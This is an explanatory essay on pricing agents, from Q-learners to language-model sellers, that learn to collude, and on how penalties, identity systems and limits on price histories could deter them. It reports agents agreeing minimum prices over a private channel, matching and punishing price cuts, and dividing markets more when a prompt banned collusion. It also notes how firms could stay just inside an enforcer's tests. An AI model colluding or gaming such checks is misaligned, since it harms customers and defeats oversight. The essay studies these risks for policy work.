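A pricing program may learn to charge the high price without anyone telling it to. Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, keeps an estimate of what each move will earn in each situation. After every round, it adjusts the estimate for the move it made, using the payoff it received and its highest current estimate of earnings from later rounds.

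Economists simulated markets of such learners before language models could set prices, and found that some learners kept prices high by punishing price cuts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), even learners with no memory of earlier rounds cooperated in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma, though in irregular cycles. Retaliation cannot explain this, because the learners did not know what the other player had done.

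*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2025) proves that learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate and to retaliate against defection. Both learners start by always defecting, but they have an untested, optimistic estimate of what cooperating would earn after mutual defection. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defecting falls towards what it really earns. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, both try cooperating.

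The agents still defect after a round of mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the value they estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, until both prefer to keep cooperating. They have then learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy under which a lone defection leads to one round of mutual defection.

That punishment deters a learner only if the learner gives the next round enough weight. With the usual payoffs, even a slightly impatient player would defect, so the proof does not cover those payoffs. In the pricing example, the weight must be above (24 − 20)/(20 − 12) = 0.5, which a patient seller would easily meet.

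The proof also assumes that both players act on the same table of estimates and rarely experiment. Rival shops would normally have separate tables, although Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables also cooperated most of the time. In their own simulations, learners that experimented on a fifth of their moves never learned to cooperate.

Other learning methods usually lead to competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven methods other than Q-learning in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings reached competitive prices. However, there is some evidence of the risk in real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017 and raised profit margins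 only where several competitors used it.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need much less practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which two GPT-4 agents priced competing products for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. The researchers then restarted runs from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent set higher prices than it had the first time, which suggests that concern about retaliation helped keep prices up.

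In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same costs each aimed to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without it, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards the same price. In the example above, the shops' prices would match whether both charged £12 or both charged £15. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but does not say how far prices were above costs.

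In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured price levels. Their sellers ran on open DeepSeek models and could communicate only through their prices. Most were told to value future profits, but one condition included a short-sighted seller that considered only the current round's profits.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two alike** | 22% |
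| **Three alike** | 36% |
| **Four alike** | 11% |
| **Five alike** | 3% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Only one sees the other's past prices** | 7% |
| **A language model and a Q-learner** | 2% to 8% |
| **A larger and a smaller language model** | 21% |

Collusion therefore broke down easily when sellers differed in their aims, information or learning method. A difference in model size barely mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. The results for four and five sellers also suggest that Anthropic's larger groups may have needed the private channel or more capable models to keep prices high.

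Communication makes it easier for agents to collude, but collusion is not always profitable. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet sellers often made less profit in sessions where they colluded more, so an agent's owner who looked only at profits could miss the collusion.

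### A ban with and without penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with a ban backed by penalties. They used Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, so they could avoid competing by each specialising in a different one.

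The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and pairs of different models. Each pair played under three conditions:

- no rules beyond the aim of maximising profit
- a notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms
- published rules, which a program enforced by checking output every round

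Under the published rules, a first violation brought a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could return to good standing by spreading their production across both products. The table gives the results of 90 runs in each condition.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
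| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average collusion score (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced rules lowered the average score for all six pairs of models. The ban in the prompt helped some pairs and made others worse. For two copies of GPT-5 Mini, it raised the score from 2.93 to 3.60.

This is strong evidence that enforced rules changed how the firms divided the market, but weaker evidence that fines alone were responsible. Under the enforced rules, each firm also received a notice every round with its standing and advice to diversify its production. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

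The collusion score also uses the same signs of specialisation and concentration that trigger the fines. These signs do not always mean that buyers pay more. In the earlier study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the costs and demand reported there, 85 units of a product would sell at 57.50 each. Firms that each maximised their own profit without coordinating would supply about 73 units at a price of about 63. The specialised firms would count as severe colluders, although their customers would pay less.

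The firms earned about 16% less under the enforced rules than with no rules. This drop does not show that buyers benefited either, because some of it came from the fines, which do not help buyers.

Garra measured prices directly, using two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. On Garra's scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. When the sellers' instructions stressed profitability, their prices averaged 0.57 with no regulation, 0.24 with a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market, and 0.08 when a penalty reduced their profits for charging high prices. The sellers did not know about the penalty and saw only their lower profits.

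The warning removed more than half of the excess in this experiment, so written bans sometimes help. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, unlike the GPT-5 Mini firms that divided the market more when told not to. The markets and the wording differed, and Garra ran each condition only seven times. Still, penalties did better than a written ban in both direct comparisons.

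### What an enforcer needs

As with the penalties described earlier, the expected fine must at least match what a firm gains by colluding. In the pricing example, each shop gains £8 a day from the high price. If an enforcer has a 2% chance of detecting the cartel on any day, the fine must be at least £400 per shop. The fine must also fall on somebody who will feel the loss, and using agents creates several ways to avoid that.

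#### Identity and liability

In *Institutional AI*, an agent's first violation brings only a warning, so an owner who replaced the agent with a newly named copy after every warning would never pay a fine. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for cryptographic identities that agents cannot forge. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests credentials that others can verify, and proof of personhood to stop one owner from posing as many.

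An unforgeable identity proves that the same agent took two actions, but not who is responsible for them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents need shared systems outside themselves, much as the internet needs common protocols. These systems would connect an agent's actions to a person or a company, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and remedy harm.

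That connection matters because an agent can lose only what its owner has given it. If a shop's agent controls an account with £50 in it, a £400 fine costs the owner only £50 unless the enforcer can collect the other £350 from the owner.

Even when an enforcer knows who owns an agent, existing law may not apply. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* points out that competition law generally relies on proof of intent and agreement. Anthropic's agents left evidence of an agreement by using their private channel, but two agents that only watch each other's public prices may leave none, and their owners may never have intended a cartel.

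A law could make owners liable for the high prices themselves, but a court would need to know the competitive price. Garra's penalty depended on that figure, which could be calculated because the experiment used a known formula for demand. In a real market, a price rise may reflect higher costs or more customers.

Mistaken penalties are a related risk. In *Institutional AI*, the enforcer warned or penalized at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. About 43 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, so at least 34 of those included a warning or a penalty. Enforcement may have reduced collusion in those runs, or the enforcer may have acted against firms that weren't colluding.

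#### Records that sellers can misuse

An enforcer needs records of what agents did, but the same records can help a cartel. A public history lets users of a shared service recognise and punish anyone who sends too many requests, and it lets sellers in a market do the same to anyone who cuts prices. When Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's past prices from the other, the average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. They see this as support for the reasoning behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. That case targeted the sharing of information between competitors.

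Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plans only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. These set-ups differed in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the price history. Still, an auditor who checked only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of high prices.

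A platform could give the full record to the enforcer and less of it to the sellers. Current prices would be hard to withhold, since customers need to see them and a seller's agent can look at the same listings. Past prices are easier to restrict, although a seller can build its own history by checking the listings every day.

#### An enforcer with interests of its own

The enforcer in *Institutional AI* is a program that applies fixed tests and keeps a permanent log of its decisions. Agents cannot flatter or persuade it as they might a language model, and outsiders can check whether it followed the published rules. But firms that know the tests may learn to stay just within them, a limitation Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list. For example, if the tests check for specialisation, two firms could make equal amounts of both products and still restrict total output.

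Whoever runs the program may also gain from the cartel. In the pricing example, customers spend £144 a day when both shops charge £12 and £120 when both charge £15. A platform that takes a percentage of sales would therefore earn more when the shops compete, while one that takes a percentage of their profits would earn more from the cartel. A platform that kept the fines would have a reason to let violations continue. How a platform earns its money is easier to check than its good faith, so a government could regulate that before trusting the platform to police its sellers.

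### Would agents that care about others collude?

Defenders of direct alignment can reply that agents who care about everyone affected would not form a cartel, so there would be less to enforce. This depends on whose interests the agents count. Suppose A gives B's profit *w* times the weight of its own shop's profit and ignores the customers. If B charges £15, A values charging £15 at 20 + 20*w* and charging £12 at 24. A therefore stays at £15 if *w* is at least 0.2, even if the two shops will never compete again. The concern for the other player that solves the ordinary prisoner's dilemma makes this cartel easier to sustain.

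Suppose A gives the same weight to the customers, who lose £30 when both shops charge £15. It then values the high price at 20 + 20*w* − 30*w*, or 20 − 10*w*, which is always less than the 24 it gets from undercutting B. A would therefore undercut B on a single day, but over repeated days the threat of retaliation could still keep its price high if it preferred the cartel to competition. A values a day on which both shops charge £12 at 12 + 12*w*, so it prefers competition once *w* is above 4/11, or about 0.36.

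One seller of this kind would be enough to protect the customers. If A charges £12, B sells nothing at £15 and has to lower its price. A considerate agent often loses out to a selfish one, but here each shop earns £12. The danger comes from A's owner, who would earn £20 if A joined the cartel.

Garra's experiment offers some support for the idea that one independent seller can break a cartel. When Garra added a third seller that chose random prices around the competitive level, the other two averaged −0.37 on the scale described above. Part of this drop came from ordinary competition for customers, and the third seller's prices were not based on concern for anyone's welfare. A regulator might still find it easier to help a new seller enter than to prove that existing ones are colluding.

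Current safety training does not seem to produce agents that count customers in this way. In Anthropic's pricing game, one agent proposed coordination, arguing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", where "everyone" meant the sellers.

Lu and colleagues came closer to testing the reply. They had pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds, using GPT-4o and their two fine-tuned versions of it, one selfish and one partly universalising. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93.

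| Pair | Average price, instructions stress profit | Average price, instructions mention undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of GPT-4o** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Two selfish agents** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Two universalising agents** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The universalising agents charged the least under both sets of instructions, but their prices were still about 11% above the competitive level when the instructions stressed profit. Pairing one with a selfish agent did not break the cartel either, as both agents' prices then averaged between 1.65 and 1.69. Lu and colleagues ran each condition only two or three times.

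The training also fitted the reply poorly, because the universalising formula described earlier leaves out the customers and, for the two shops, favours the cartel. An agent using the formula gives weight *κ* to what it would earn if its rival acted as it does. Against a high-priced rival, it values charging £12 at 24 − 12*κ*, so it charges £15 if *κ* is at least 1/3. The agents' lower prices must therefore have come from something other than applying the formula correctly, perhaps a general wariness about taking advantage of others.

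A better test would train agents to count their customers' losses and then have owners tell them to raise profits. The agents would also need a way to estimate those losses, because a shop's agent sees what its customers pay but not how much the item was worth to the people who didn't buy it.
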